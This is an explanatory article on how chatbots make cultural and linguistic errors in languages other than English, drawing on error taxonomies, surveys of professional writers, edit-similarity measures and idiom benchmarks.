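# Cultural and linguistic errors in chatbot writing outside English, and how writers judge them

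## What counts as a cultural or linguistic error

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini write fluent text in dozens of languages, but native speakers often notice something off: an idiom that nobody uses, a form of address too familiar for the occasion, a custom in the wrong place. Some of these faults are plain mistakes, and others are harder to define. *JuICE* (2026), a collection of chatbot answers with errors that native speakers marked or confirmed, includes a story set in Bangladesh whose character is in a coffee shop. The grammar is fine and nothing in the story is false, since Bangladeshi cities do have coffee shops. But it reads as if it happened in another country, because a local reader would expect a *tong*, a roadside tea stall. The national statistics bureau's 2021 survey put the number of these stalls at 344,687, with 159,393 of them in cities, according to The Daily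 Star's *Seven unique facts about tea culture in Bangladesh*. Strangers discuss the newspaper there, students make friends, and some couples choose a stall for their first date, as The Financial Express' *chayer tong brews the essence of bangaliyana life* describes.

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that predicts the next piece of a text from what came before. Developers first train the model on a very large collection of text, a stage called pretraining. The model picks up grammar, facts and habits of style in roughly the proportions in which they appear in that collection. In post-training, developers turn the model into a chatbot by training it further on example answers and on human preferences, meaning people's judgments about which of several answers is better.

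Languages differ enormously in how much digital text is available for the first stage. High-resource languages have a lot, with English the extreme case, and low-resource languages have little. The number of speakers is a poor guide to how much text a language has. Bengali, for example, has well over 200 million speakers but much less text online than that would suggest. The amount of text also doesn't fully determine how well a model does in a language. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a review of research on models that grade text in many languages, points out that linguistic and cultural competence can be independent of each other. For example, a model may write correct Korean but be wrong about life in Korea.

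An idiom is a fixed expression whose meaning a reader cannot work out from its words, such as the English "nailed it". Register is the level of formality and the tone that a situation calls for, including forms of address. Korean speakers mark it in nearly every sentence and notice when it is wrong. *Culture is Everywhere* (Oh, Cha and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a forum post by a Korean user who had thought of ChatGPT as an assistant and felt a bit offended when it began to answer in the same informal speech the user was using.

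### Thin and thick errors

The difference between a misspelling and a misplaced coffee shop corresponds to a distinction from philosophy and anthropology between thin and thick description. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle imagined two boys who rapidly contract their right eyelids. One has a twitch and the other is winking at a friend, but a camera would record the same movement for both. *The Interpretation of Cultures* (Geertz, 1973) takes up the example, including Ryle's third boy, who parodies the wink and may practise the parody at home in front of a mirror. A thin description reports only the movement of the eyelid, so it is the same for all of them. A thick description reports what each boy is doing, which requires the observer to know the code the boys share. Geertz held that ethnography consists of thick description, and he compared the work to that of a literary critic.

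Jasmine is a similar case to the wink. In *JuICE*, stories set in Indonesia use its scent as a pleasant city smell or call it "a harbinger of peace". According to the annotation on the second phrase, a sudden smell of jasmine in a Javanese setting suggests death and the presence of a spirit, partly because people wash the dead with the flowers and scatter them over the body at funerals. Yet Javanese brides wear strings of jasmine in their hair. Looking up what jasmine means in Indonesia would therefore not settle whether the sentence is wrong, because that depends on whether the flower is in a bride's hair or its scent has suddenly appeared with no clear source.

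In *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI*, Qadri, Díaz and colleagues (2025) applied the distinction to AI-generated images rather than text. They recruited 37 people in Sri Lanka, Pakistan and India. Each participant wrote prompts that combined an identity with a local landmark or event, commented on the resulting images, and then discussed them with others in a workshop of about four hours. The researchers left "good" and "representation" undefined so that the participants would define them.

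They distilled the discussions into five dimensions. Incorrectness covers things with one right form, such as Sri Lanka's Lotus Tower, which participants could not get the model to draw properly. The others take more knowledge of how people live:

- Missingness: a Sri Lankan participant noticed that no image showed a beach, although the country is an island.
- Specificity: an Indian participant could tell from the style of a sari which region it belonged to.
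- Coherence: another objected to people boating at a gurdwara, a Sikh place of worship, where nobody does that.
- Connotation: the men in the pictures of Pakistan all had beards, and participants read this as a Western stereotype of them.

When the researchers asked why an image was wrong, several people could say little more than "there's a vibe". Participants also disagreed, for instance over whether traditional dress in a picture of Pakistani women was honest or backward-looking. Both findings make it harder to write the rules down in advance.

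### Eight categories

*JuICE* extends the five dimensions to text and adds two linguistic categories and a logical one. In this scheme, a thin error is a surface mistake that someone can check, such as a misspelling or a false claim about a custom. A thick error is a problem with connotation, fit, specificity or tone that takes cultural judgment to notice. The examples below all come from chatbot answers in the collection.

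| Category | Depth | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit linguistic error | Thin | Grammar, spelling or vocabulary | The Indonesian for "soybean" (*kacang kedelai*) stands where the text means soy milk (*susu kedelai*) |
| Implicit linguistic error | Thick | Tone, register or naturalness | "Nailed It!" as encouragement for Korean students, who would expect a Korean exam phrase such as *hapgyeok* ("pass") |
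| Cultural inaccuracy | Thin | A checkable fact about a culture | An undergraduate degree in environmental science at Universitas Gadjah Mada, which offers no such programme |
| Cultural incoherence | Thick | Real elements that do not belong together | Making traditional Indonesian snacks as an activity in an educational garden |
| Cultural specificity error | Thick | The boundaries of a concept | A slash that equates "religious activities" with *pengajian*, an Islamic practice, in a country with six recognised religions |
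| Cultural connotation error | Thick | Symbolic or emotional weight | A Black man with a factory background who "didn't seem like the obvious choice for a tutor" |
| Cultural missingness | Thick | Context that the answer needs and lacks | A list of Indonesia's minority religions without Catholicism or Confucianism |
| Logical error | Neither | Reasoning, independent of culture | A "watch sticker" for keeping time in an exam |

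These categories overlap. The coffee shop could count as incoherence, because it clashes with the setting, or as missingness, because the tea stall is absent. Some of *JuICE*'s own examples fit their category poorly. One "inaccuracy" is a US bus driver who commands other buses by shouting, which is more an implausible behaviour than a false fact. One "incoherence" is a pizza cone filled with *capcay*, a Chinese-Indonesian vegetable dish, and the complaint is mostly that the dough would go soggy.

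The native-speaker annotators marked error spans, the exact stretches of text they thought were wrong, and explained each one in their own words. A language model later sorted the errors into the eight categories, which the annotators never used. When humans sorted a sample of 191 errors, their agreement was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.59 (this measure corrects for chance, and 1 is perfect agreement). Counts for a single category therefore warrant some caution.

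Other studies use different categories. *Multilingual in Name Only?* (2026), a study of 93 Urdu stories by three chatbots, has thirteen labels, which its annotation team developed by reading a sample of stories and listing the errors that kept coming up. *TALES* (2025) has seven categories, including clichés, which *JuICE* would have to count as specificity or connotation. The table also has no row for translationese, the features that make a text read as if it had been translated from another language. A literal translation that misuses a word is an explicit error, and a sentence that is merely stilted is an implicit one. None of these lists is the correct one, but the line between thin and thick is probably more useful than the finer divisions because it depends on whether an outsider with a dictionary and an encyclopedia could have caught the mistake.

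### Culture and its stand-ins

Five of the eight categories depend heavily on the word "culture", which nobody has defined in a way that can be measured directly. Geertz found eleven definitions in about twenty-seven pages of Clyde Kluckhohn's introduction to anthropology, *Mirror for Man*, after which Kluckhohn resorted to similes, comparing culture to a map, a sieve and a matrix. Geertz's own definition, that culture consists of the "webs of significance" in which people live, is more coherent but includes little that an engineer could count.

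Researchers on language models have mostly avoided defining culture. Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs*, read 90 papers and found no explicit definition of it in any of them. Culture was instead defined implicitly by the choice of dataset. If a study tests a model on the festivals of Indonesia, a country stands in for a people, and festivals stand in for their way of life. By their count, 37 of the papers used region as the stand-in for a group, 35 used language and 17 used both. The field has grown quickly since, but Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues (2026), in *CultureMINE*, reviewed more than 375 papers and concluded that dataset builders still rely more on coarse stand-ins than on frameworks from social science.

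Country and language are the usual stand-ins for culture, and both are imprecise. A country contains many groups, and some benchmarks use even broader categories. *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (2025) criticises the SeaExam benchmark for putting Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under a single label. Language is no better, because people in many cultures speak English, while the Nordic countries share much of a culture but speak several languages. *Self-Pluralising Culture Alignment for Large Language Models* (2024) gives this as a reason not to use language as a stand-in. *CULEMO* (2025) tested how well models understand emotional reactions in different countries, with prompts in the local language. Naming the country in the prompt raised GPT-4's accuracy by 1% in Spanish and by 21% in Hindi, so a prompt in Hindi had not been enough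 to establish that the question was about India. GPT-4 is now an old model, and the size of the gap may well have changed.

Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman (2025), in *Culture is Not Trivia*, think that better stand-ins for culture would not solve this problem. They examined the limitations that researchers reported in 57 papers from 2022 to 2024. About 36% of the papers used nationality as a stand-in, and in about 37% the researchers openly questioned whether their stand-in could represent a culture. Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman think a gap in theory underlies these limitations. Drawing on sociolinguistics, they describe culture as something people continually make through interaction, which a fixed list of facts about foods and customs cannot capture.

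Zhou and colleagues' most pointed argument is against datasets that researchers gather from online talk about cultures. Some Americans say "pop" for a fizzy drink, which marks them as Midwestern. The belief that Midwesterners say "pop" is a separate piece of culture, which circulates among people who talk about Midwesterners and can outlast the habit itself. A program that collects statements of the form "people in group X do Y" collects such beliefs. Zhou and colleagues conclude that it can only learn stereotypes, and that it misses whatever people do without commenting on it. "Only" seems too strong, because a widely held belief about a group can also be true. Their second claim is harder to dispute. Oh and colleagues mention that Koreans often open an email to a superior with a seasonal greeting or a remark about the weather. A model could pass any quiz on Korean holidays and still leave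 out this opening when it writes such an email.

Defenders of stand-ins accept much of this criticism. Adilazuarda and colleagues call the usual comparison of "Western" with other cultures sociologically problematic, since the West has as many different groups as anywhere else. They also call it practically useful, because a rough division is enough to show that models represent non-Western practices poorly. They accept it on the condition that researchers say which facet of culture a dataset captures. Several later studies do something similar. *Is It Bad to Work All the Time?* (2025) compares four countries and acknowledges the limits of doing so, citing Zhou and colleagues. *CuBEs* (2026) also uses countries, and presents its results as a step toward mapping broad differences, not as a definition of any nation's consensus. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (2026),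 which reviews more than 50 papers, accepts countries, prompt languages and surveys as partial measures on the same terms.

How well this reply works depends on the kind of error. No group of Indonesian speakers uses *kacang kedelai* to mean soy milk, so "Indonesian" is a good label for the people who can catch that mistake. But the annotation about jasmine relies on Javanese culture in particular, and an Indonesian from another island might let the sentence pass. Stating the limit tells readers how far to trust a result, but the result may still be wrong for the people the stand-in leaves out. *JuICE* acknowledges the same weakness. Its annotators came mainly from universities, and older or less educated readers might have marked other things.

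Zhou and colleagues propose a more modest aim called localization. Developers would first name the application and its audience, then ask which differences the system has to account for. For a health chatbot, differences in medical literacy may matter more than nationality. Developers would still have to decide who belongs to the group, but they would have to do so openly and for a purpose.

### Measuring detection

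Once annotators have marked the error spans in a text, researchers can use those marks as an answer key and score another reader against it. That reader may be a person or an LLM judge, a language model that grades or finds errors in the output of a language model. Three numbers are standard:

- Precision is the share of flagged errors that are real.
- Recall is the share of real errors that the reader flags.
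- F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

Suppose a text has 20 real errors and a judge flags 10 spans, of which 5 are real errors. Precision is 0.50 (5 of 10 flags) and recall is 0.25 (5 of 20 errors). F1 is their harmonic mean, 0.33, which is closer to the lower figure than the ordinary average of 0.375 is. A judge therefore cannot get a high F1 by flagging everything or by flagging only the one error it is sure of.

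An error counts as "real" here if the annotators agreed on it. *JuICE* keeps an error only if every human validator accepted it, so its answer key is clean but incomplete, and a judge loses precision for flagging a subtle error on which the validators split. Oh and colleagues raise a related objection to F1, which is that it assumes one correct answer and so penalises culturally valid variation. This matters little for misspellings, but for thick errors a low score can reflect either a poor judge or a reasonable one who reads the culture differently from two particular annotators.

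## How professional writers find and correct the errors

Annotators mark error spans because a researcher has asked them to look for faults. A professional writer, meaning someone paid to write or edit texts, finds the same faults while preparing a text for publication. The writer may leave a clumsy phrase because nobody will mind it, or rewrite a correct sentence because it is dull. Edits are therefore a less complete record of errors than annotators' marks, but they show which errors somebody thought worth fixing and include a replacement.

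The most detailed evidence on such edits comes from *Voices of Freelance Professional Writers on AI* (Ivanova, Fedorova and colleagues, 2025), which put 64 questions to 301 writers between 1 January and 10 February 2025. Between 11 February and 12 March, 36 of these writers had a chatbot draft an advertisement in a language other than English, corrected the draft and explained their changes. The study first appeared in April 2025 as *Surveying Professional Writers on AI*. The researchers revised it that July and again in 2026, by which time they had changed their interpretation of the size of the edits.

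### The writers and how they work

All of the writers worked through Toloka, a crowdsourcing platform that supplies AI developers with labelled data. Most of the research team also worked at Toloka. The team chose writers by language proficiency, writing experience and degrees in subjects such as journalism, linguistics and philology, and paid them their usual hourly rate. The 301 writers were born in 49 countries. Nearly 40% held a master's degree and 37% an undergraduate degree. Over half also had a job or studies unrelated to writing. The survey covered non-fiction, such as journalism, corporate blogs and technical writing.

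This selection could bias the results in either direction. Freelancers who take work from an AI data company are presumably somewhat comfortable with the technology, which could make them more lenient, although 27% of them did not use chatbots themselves. Some may judge chatbot output as part of their work, so they could notice faults that a newspaper editor would miss. A survey of one platform cannot separate these effects.

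To draft the questionnaire, the researchers interviewed five volunteers who had each spent at least ten years writing or editing. The five spoke Zulu, Brazilian Portuguese, Hindi, Filipino and Afrikaans. Ten more writers then commented on the structure and wording, so the answer options came from both earlier surveys and experienced writers and editors.

Most of the writers either used chatbots regularly or didn't use them at all. Of the 73% who used them, 56% did so almost always and 35% often. Age, gender and experience made no measurable difference, but occupation did. People in public relations and communications used chatbots most and academic writers used them least, probably because academic work has stricter standards of factual accuracy. Over 90% preferred ChatGPT to other chatbots, and 65% of users had no paid subscription. Three quarters of those who worked in English refined the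 output in several rounds by clarifying their request and specifying the audience. Only 7% had no strategy. Much of the correction therefore happens through prompts, before the writers edit the text themselves.

Writers reported unnatural language more often than any other disadvantage. Their other main complaints were factual inaccuracies, invented references and ignorance of recent events, while fewer than 3% put toxic content among their top three. More than 90% of the chatbot users worked with them mainly in English, so most of those who complained about unnatural language were probably describing English text, and their complaints are weak evidence about other languages. Writers without a paid subscription were more likely to complain about unnatural language. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (χ² = 17.94), but the association is fairly weak. The free models may have written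 worse, or people who disliked the prose may have seen no reason to pay for it, and the survey data can't distinguish between these explanations.

Ivanova and colleagues report "over 60%" for five limitations of chatbots, but this figure cannot apply to each limitation separately. Respondents could mark at most three, and if more than 60% had marked each of the five, they would have averaged more than three marks per person. The figure might instead be the share of writers who marked at least one of the five, which would be a much weaker finding.

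Over half of the writers said they recognised machine-written text in most cases, and fewer than 2% said they could not do it at all. Writers with more experience tended to be slightly more confident, with a rank correlation of 0.13 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). The questionnaire did not test whether they could recognise such text, so experiments that compare trained readers with others are a better guide to this ability. Recognising that a machine wrote a text is also a different skill from saying what is wrong with it.

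About half of the writers thought that chatbots had not changed their style, and most of the rest reported a slight or moderate influence. The more often writers used a chatbot, the more influence they reported (a correlation of 0.21). More experienced writers reported less (−0.15). If frequent users do drift towards the chatbot's style, they may gradually stop noticing, when they edit, phrases that other readers would find odd. This is speculation, though. The correlations are weak, and a questionnaire of this length allows so many comparisons that a few such correlations would turn up by chance.

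### Ratings of other languages against English

Writers who used chatbots in a language other than English rated the chatbots' performance in that language on a scale where English was 10. The table shows the ratings for German and French, which had the most raters, and for Arabic and Swahili.

| Language | Mean rating (English = 10) | Standard deviation | Raters | Likely range of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
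| French | 8.5 | 1.12 | 24 | 8.0 to 9.0 |
| German | 8.0 | 1.47 | 25 | 7.4 to 8.6 |
| Arabic | 7.56 | 1.12 | 16 | 6.9 to 8.2 |
| Swahili | 7.25 | 2.11 | 8 | 5.4 to 9.1 |

The last column gives a rough 95% confidence interval, calculated from the other columns. It treats the raters as a random sample of writers in that language, which they were not, so the real uncertainty is larger. Even without that extra uncertainty, French and German could easily be in this order by chance. The gap between French and Arabic is probably real for writers of this kind. Swahili could rank almost anywhere because its eight raters disagreed widely.

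The rest of the ranking is mostly weaker than this, because 19 of the 26 languages, including those at both ends of the list, had only one or two raters. Hebrew comes first with a mean of 9.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, which is what one 9 and one 10 give. Nigerian Pidgin comes last at 2.0, below Bemba at 3.0 and Yoruba at 4.0. The scores only partly fit the expectation that chatbots do badly in low-resource languages, since Hausa, which also has little digital text, got 8.0, the same as German. Hausa's score also comes from only one or two raters. The ranking is probably too weak to cite for most languages, so it makes sense to check the number of raters before citing it for any particular one.

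The design of the question also affected the result. The scale stopped at 10, so a writer who thought that a chatbot wrote better Spanish than English could not say so. The 2025 version reports no evidence of better performance in any other language, but the ratings could not have supplied any. On a separate, more informative question, most respondents agreed that the output was more accurate and relevant in English, and that chatbots struggled elsewhere with grammar, vocabulary or idiomatic expressions. Another 22% saw similar performance in both of their languages, and the written comments mention parity for French, German, Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Swahili, among others.

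Different people rated each language, so the ratings had no common standard. A demanding German copywriter could give a 6 to an advertisement that an easygoing one would give a 9. The rating also combines all aspects of the writing in one number, so an 8 for Arabic might come from a writer who found the grammar slightly off, or from one who found the grammar perfect but the customs wrong.

The section on other languages was optional. A writer who had tried a chatbot in Yoruba, disliked the result and gone back to English had less reason to fill it in than one who used it every day. This would make the averages too high, especially in the languages that chatbots handle worst.

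### Writers who avoid their own language

Nearly half of the chatbot users who knew another language still used chatbots only in English. Some felt little need for anything else. Others believed that chatbots did not support their language. Speakers of Swahili, Urdu, Bulgarian, Turkish, Tagalog and Georgian chose the answer "I'm sure AI chatbots can't speak my language", although at least ChatGPT supported all six. In this group, 60% had never tried using a chatbot in another language. Those who had tried were generally satisfied with the performance.

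Even researchers are not entirely clear about what counts as support. The 2025 version lists Urdu as a language that writers could not use because it was unsupported, then a few lines later as one that speakers wrongly thought was unsupported. It also lists Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin as unsupported, but both have a score in the ratings, so at least one writer must have obtained some text in each. A chatbot will often produce text in a language that its developer does not list. Writers need to know whether that text is good enough to edit, and speakers who wrongly thought their language was unsupported could not know this if they had never tried it.

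The survey shows that some Georgian writers avoid using chatbots in Georgian without having seen any of the Georgian they produce. Low use among Georgian writers would therefore be poor evidence of low quality. Writers who have never seen the output also can't report its errors.

Writers who used chatbots in another language did so mainly for work. Nearly half of the native or fluent speakers used them daily for professional tasks in that language. Translation and summarising were the most common writing tasks. About 70% wrote their prompts directly in the target language, and 20% wrote them in English and then translated the output. In the second case, errors in the final text may come from the translation and not from the original answer.

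### Whether writers see their culture represented

The questionnaire asked separately how well chatbots represent the writer's culture, since a text in English can also be right or wrong about life in Kenya. Of all respondents, 13.6% (about 41 people) said their culture was not represented, 26% (about 78) said it was slightly represented, and 29% (about 87) could not say. Among those with an opinion, 56% chose one of the two lowest answers.

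All 301 writers answered this question, including those who worked only in English, and it is harder to tell which cultures the dissatisfied ones had in mind. The researchers inferred possible backgrounds from writers' country of birth, country of residence and languages, rather than asking them to define their own culture. This avoids a difficult question on the form, but it relies on stand-ins for culture that researchers have criticised elsewhere. Someone born in Lagos who lives in Berlin and writes in German might have had any of several cultures in mind.

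Some of the 29% who could not say may never have asked a chatbot about anything local, which is likely for people who use it to polish English copy. Others may have found the question too vague to answer. "Cannot say" is the right answer for a writer who has asked for many product descriptions but never a wedding speech. A rating from that writer would have made the results less reliable, even though they would have looked more complete.

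### The editing task

The researchers added the editing task because general impressions do not show what an error looks like. Each participant used a chatbot of their choice to write an advertisement in a language other than English for a local event, prompting it as often as they liked until they were satisfied with a version. They then edited that version by hand into a final text. They submitted the chatbot conversation, the version they had accepted, the final text and comments on their changes, especially on any cultural or linguistic problems. The researchers expected the task to take about 45 minutes.

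An advertisement for a local event is a good test because it makes several demands at once. It addresses the reader directly, so the chatbot must pick a level of formality. It has to sound inviting, which calls for the stock phrases and wordplay that advertisers use in that language. It also mentions food, music or customs that readers know well and the chatbot may get wrong. For the same reasons, it is a poor guide to other kinds of writing, such as technical manuals, which leave far less room for cultural errors.

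The researchers invited 120 people, and 36 completed the task. The invitations favoured writers who had given chatbots low ratings in the questionnaire and writers who had left detailed comments. This was a sensible way to collect examples of errors, since writers who report no problems supply none. But the participants were more critical and more articulate than the 301 as a whole, who were themselves an unusual group. Any figure for how often writers changed something is therefore likely to be higher than in a random sample from the same platform.

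Ten of the 36 wrote their prompts in English even though they wanted a text in another language. This may matter for some errors. For example, an English prompt that says "invite the reader" doesn't show whether to address the reader as *Sie* or *du*, the formal and informal German words for "you", while a German prompt may. Ten people spread over several languages are too few to test whether English prompts led to more corrections.

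The participants also used older chatbots, those available in February and March 2025, and several generations of models have replaced them since. The examples below are still useful for describing kinds of error, but they provide little evidence of how often current models make them.

### What the writers changed

The study had 36 participants, and its appendix contains 34 numbered reports of edits. The reports are easier to understand when grouped by what the writer noticed rather than by language, because writers in different languages often objected to the same kinds of problems.

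Some writers noticed the form of address. In a German advertisement for a village festival, one changed the chatbot's formal *Sie* to the informal *Du*. *Sie* is stiff for a village festival, where many of the visitors know each other, though it is correct German and could well suit an advertisement for a bank. A grammar checker would accept either, so the correction depends on knowing the event and who goes to it. Under the eight categories, this is a thick, implicit linguistic error.

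Writers also comment on phrases that break no rule but that they would not have chosen. A Swahili example is *chochea moyo*, literally "stir up the heart". *Chochea* means to stoke a fire and, by extension, to incite people, so the phrase may be a word-for-word copy of an English expression about stirring hearts. A French example is *utilisés avec délicatesse*, "used with delicacy", in which each word is correct but the combination is odd.

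The German phrase *Festivalfeeling pur* ("pure festival feeling") is a more debatable case. German advertisers like this pattern and have long sold holidays with *Natur pur* ("pure nature"), and *Feeling* is a common loanword. One could therefore defend the phrase as normal advertising language, and another copywriter might have kept it. If two native-speaker annotators had disagreed about it, *JuICE* would have dropped it from the answer key. A professional writer with a deadline changes it without needing a second opinion, so edits contain more borderline cases than an agreed list of errors does.

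The writers also caught errors about customs. An advertisement for Egypt listed the wrong foods for suhoor, the meal that Muslims eat before dawn during Ramadan. In Egypt this meal typically includes *ful*, stewed fava beans. An outsider could find the mistake by looking up what Egyptians eat at suhoor, but would first have to suspect that something was wrong. Suhoor foods differ from country to country, so a list that is right for one Muslim country can look plausible to a reader who has never been to Egypt.

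Of these five examples, only the error about suhoor foods could be corrected with a reference book. The examples don't establish what share of errors in chatbot text are thick, because the writers differed in how much they explained, and the invitations had favoured people who comment at length, who may also be the people most interested in nuance. The comments may also underrepresent misspellings, which take a second to fix and need little explanation.

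The written explanations are the most valuable part of this material. Comparing the two German texts would show that *Sie* had become *Du*, but not that the village festival was the reason. A developer who didn't know the reason might conclude that German advertisements should always use *Du*, and the next bank advertisement would then be wrong.

Six of the 36 writers made no edits or almost none, and six of the numbered reports record either no change or a change in spacing only. This counts in the chatbots' favour, since the researchers had favoured critical writers in their invitations. But these writers may have fixed everything through prompts before they accepted a version, or decided that the text was good enough for an exercise with no real client. With so few participants, the true share of similar writers who would make few or no edits could be anywhere from about 6% to 33%.

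### Measuring the size of an edit

To measure how much the writers had changed the chatbot's text, Ivanova and colleagues compared the version each writer had accepted with the final one. They used a similarity score from the programming language Python, 2M/T, where M is the number of matching characters and T is the total length of both texts. Identical texts score 1, and texts with nothing in common score 0.

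The procedure for finding M, described in Python's *difflib* documentation, starts with the longest unbroken stretch of characters that occurs in both texts. It then repeats the search between the parts to the left of that stretch in the two texts, and between the parts to the right, until no matches remain. M is the total length of all the matching stretches.

For example, "Come along!" in German is *Kommen Sie vorbei!* in formal address and *Komm vorbei!* in informal address. The longest stretch they share is *vorbei!* with the space before it, which is 8 characters. To the left of that, they share the 4 characters of *Komm*, so M is 12. The two versions have 18 and 12 characters, so T is 30, and the score, 2M/T, is 24/30, or 0.80.

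Suppose this invitation is part of a 1,000-character advertisement and the writer changes nothing else. The edit removes six characters (*en Sie*, counting the space), so M is 994, T is 1,994, and the score is 1,988/1,994, or 0.997. Yet the edit corrects the form of address, and for a reader in the village this may be the most important correction in the text. If the advertisement addressed the reader ten times and each correction removed six characters, the score would still be 0.969.

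Large edits can be just as misleading. If the writer swaps the two halves of the same advertisement without altering a word, the score falls to about 0.5, because matches have to come in the same order in both texts and the procedure can therefore match only one half. Adding 500 characters of opening times and ticket prices gives a score of 0.80, although the chatbot made no mistake and only lacked the information. The score measures how much text an edit affects, not how much the edit matters or whether there was an error at all.

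Two technical details add some noise to the score. The Python documentation warns that the score can depend on which text comes first. Comparing "tide" with "diet" gives 0.25, while comparing "diet" with "tide" gives 0.5. By default, when the program looks for matches in texts of 200 characters or more, it also ignores any character whose repetitions make up more than 1% of the text. In an advertisement, that would include most ordinary letters. The program can still extend a match across these letters once it has found a rarer character to start from, but it may miss some short matching stretches and return too low a score. Ivanova and colleagues do not say whether they turned this default off, but the effect is probably small for a text with only a few changes.

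The average score was 0.84. The researchers sorted the edits into three bands, with boundaries at 0.95 and 0.75, and classed 58% as minor, 16% as moderate and 25% as major. These percentages correspond to about 21, 6 and 9 people.

The average score of 0.84 describes few of these writers, because it falls in the moderate band, which has the fewest people in it. Most participants left the text nearly as it was, and a smaller group rewrote a good part of it. The published numbers imply that the nine major edits averaged roughly 0.4 to 0.65, so these writers typically replaced, moved or added a large part of the advertisement. A Ukrainian text that the study prints as an example scored 0.74, which makes it one of the mildest edits that could still count as major.

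The boundaries are somewhat arbitrary. In a 1,000-character advertisement, a writer could replace 50 characters, perhaps eight words, and still be at the edge of the minor band, even though that is enough to correct the form of address, an odd phrase and a wrong dish. The sample is also small. If 9 of 36 participants made major edits, the true share among similar writers could be anywhere from about one in eight to two in five.

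### Two readings of the same scores

In the 2025 version, Ivanova and colleagues took the high scores as a sign that the chatbots' outputs were mostly satisfactory. In the revised version, they read the same scores as a lower bound on how much the writers had to intervene. The old sentence about satisfactory output is still in an appendix, so a reader who looks only there will find a conclusion the researchers have since dropped.

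The revised reading is better, mainly because of the order of the task. The score compares the final text with a version that the writer had already accepted. Suppose the chatbot's first draft used *Sie* throughout, and the writer told it to use *Du* instead. The comparison starts after this correction, so the correction doesn't lower the score. Writers in the questionnaire described such step-by-step prompting as their normal way of working, at least in English. A high score may therefore come from a good first draft or from a poor one that the writer had already repaired by prompting.

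The lower bound applies only to the effort of these 36 people. Writers in general may not intervene this much, because the invitations favoured critics, and less critical writers might have changed less. It is also not a lower bound on the number of errors, because some edits only suited the writer's taste or added missing details, as a writer who knows the festival will always want to do.

The participants handed in their conversations with the chatbots, so the material for a better measure already exists. Researchers could compare the first draft with the final text, count the corrections that writers asked for in their prompts, and separate the changes a writer considered necessary from matters of preference. Someone who reads the languages could do this for all 36 conversations in a few days, and it would show how many of the 21 minor edits came after a first draft that was already good.

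## Idioms, proverbs and wordplay

When a professional writer replaces an odd phrase such as the Swahili *chochea moyo*, the edit shows that the phrase failed but not why. The chatbot may not have known the expression that a Swahili writer would use. It may have known it and still copied an English one word for word, or made up something that only sounds like an idiom. These failures involve different abilities:

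- Understanding: working out what an idiom means in a given text.
- Translating: conveying that meaning in another language, ideally with an expression its speakers use.
- Not inventing: producing only idioms that exist.
- Using idioms unprompted: choosing a fitting one when nobody has asked for it.

A chatbot can be good at one idiom skill and bad at another, so readers need to know which skill a benchmark measures to interpret its score. Most benchmarks measure understanding, probably because multiple-choice questions can test it easily.

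A model has to learn an idiom as a unit, because the words alone don't give its meaning. *Towards Figurative Language Understanding in Moroccan Darija* (R'baiti, Hmamouche and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of having dough in one's belly, which speakers of Moroccan Arabic say of someone who is hiding something. But each idiom is rare even when its words are common, and in a low-resource language the pretraining text may contain it a few times or not at all. A model can always translate the idiom word for word instead, and the result is usually grammatical, so a reader who doesn't know the original may not notice the mistake. Proverbs, which are whole sentences with a general lesson, raise the same problems.

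### Understanding idioms in context

In *Multilingual Idioms in Sentences and Conversations Across High-, Medium-, and Low-Resource Languages*, Almheiri, Elbouardi and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models understand idioms, using MIDI, a dataset of 2,278 idioms from 18 languages and dialects. Native speakers collected the idioms and wrote a sentence for each. In a Vietnamese one, a man is caught "catching fish with both hands", and both of his girlfriends leave him. For about four in five idioms, the annotators also wrote a sentence that used the idiom literally, as "kick the bucket" would be used of someone kicking an actual bucket. GPT-5 then drafted a short dialogue for each use, and native speakers revised it. The models had to pick the meaning in each context from four options, two figurative and two literal, so guessing gives 25% accuracy.

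The high-resource group consists of Chinese, Japanese and Russian, and the medium-resource group of Indonesian, Vietnamese and Emirati Arabic. The low-resource group has twelve languages and dialects, including Yoruba, Kazakh and Moroccan Arabic. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest of the nine models with 75.5%, followed by GPT-5.2 with 74.4%. These totals are misleading because they combine two very different results. The table shows accuracy in per cent for four of the models.

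| Model | Figurative: high | Figurative: medium | Figurative: low | Literal: high | Literal: medium | Literal: low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.6 | 99.2 | 94.8 | 40.2 | 72.1 | 52.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.0 | 97.2 | 86.7 | 35.2 | 76.8 | 58.9 |
| Gemma-3 (27B) | 96.9 | 96.2 | 76.4 | 43.8 | 71.7 | 53.3 |
| Mixtral (8×7B) | 79.4 | 57.9 | 35.7 | 67.0 | 80.7 | 60.1 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro almost always interprets an idiom correctly when it is used figuratively. Its overall score is low because it also tends to choose the figurative meaning when the context calls for the literal one. Almheiri and colleagues checked this by removing the context and offering only the correct figurative and literal meanings. Gemini chose the figurative one 90% of the time and Mixtral 49%. This preference explains most of Gemini's mistakes, but it can't by itself explain the high scores on figurative uses,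 because one of the wrong options is also figurative.

Native speakers of nine of the languages answered the same questions for a random 10% of the idioms and got 94% right. On those questions, the best proprietary model for each language averaged 81% and the best open model 72%. Most of the gap comes from literal uses. Gemini scored 95% on figurative uses, compared with 97% for native speakers, and 59% on literal uses, compared with 89%. The figurative score is probably more relevant for a chatbot that writes advertisements or emails, since people seldom use the words of a well-known idiom literally.

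Averaged over all nine models, accuracy was 59% for high-resource languages, 61% for medium and 50% for low. The medium group scored this high partly because the Vietnamese idioms have no literal versions, so there were no literal questions about them. On figurative questions alone, the averages were 76%, 64% and 56%, which is the expected order. The drop was small for Gemini and large for Gemma, a model that anyone can download.

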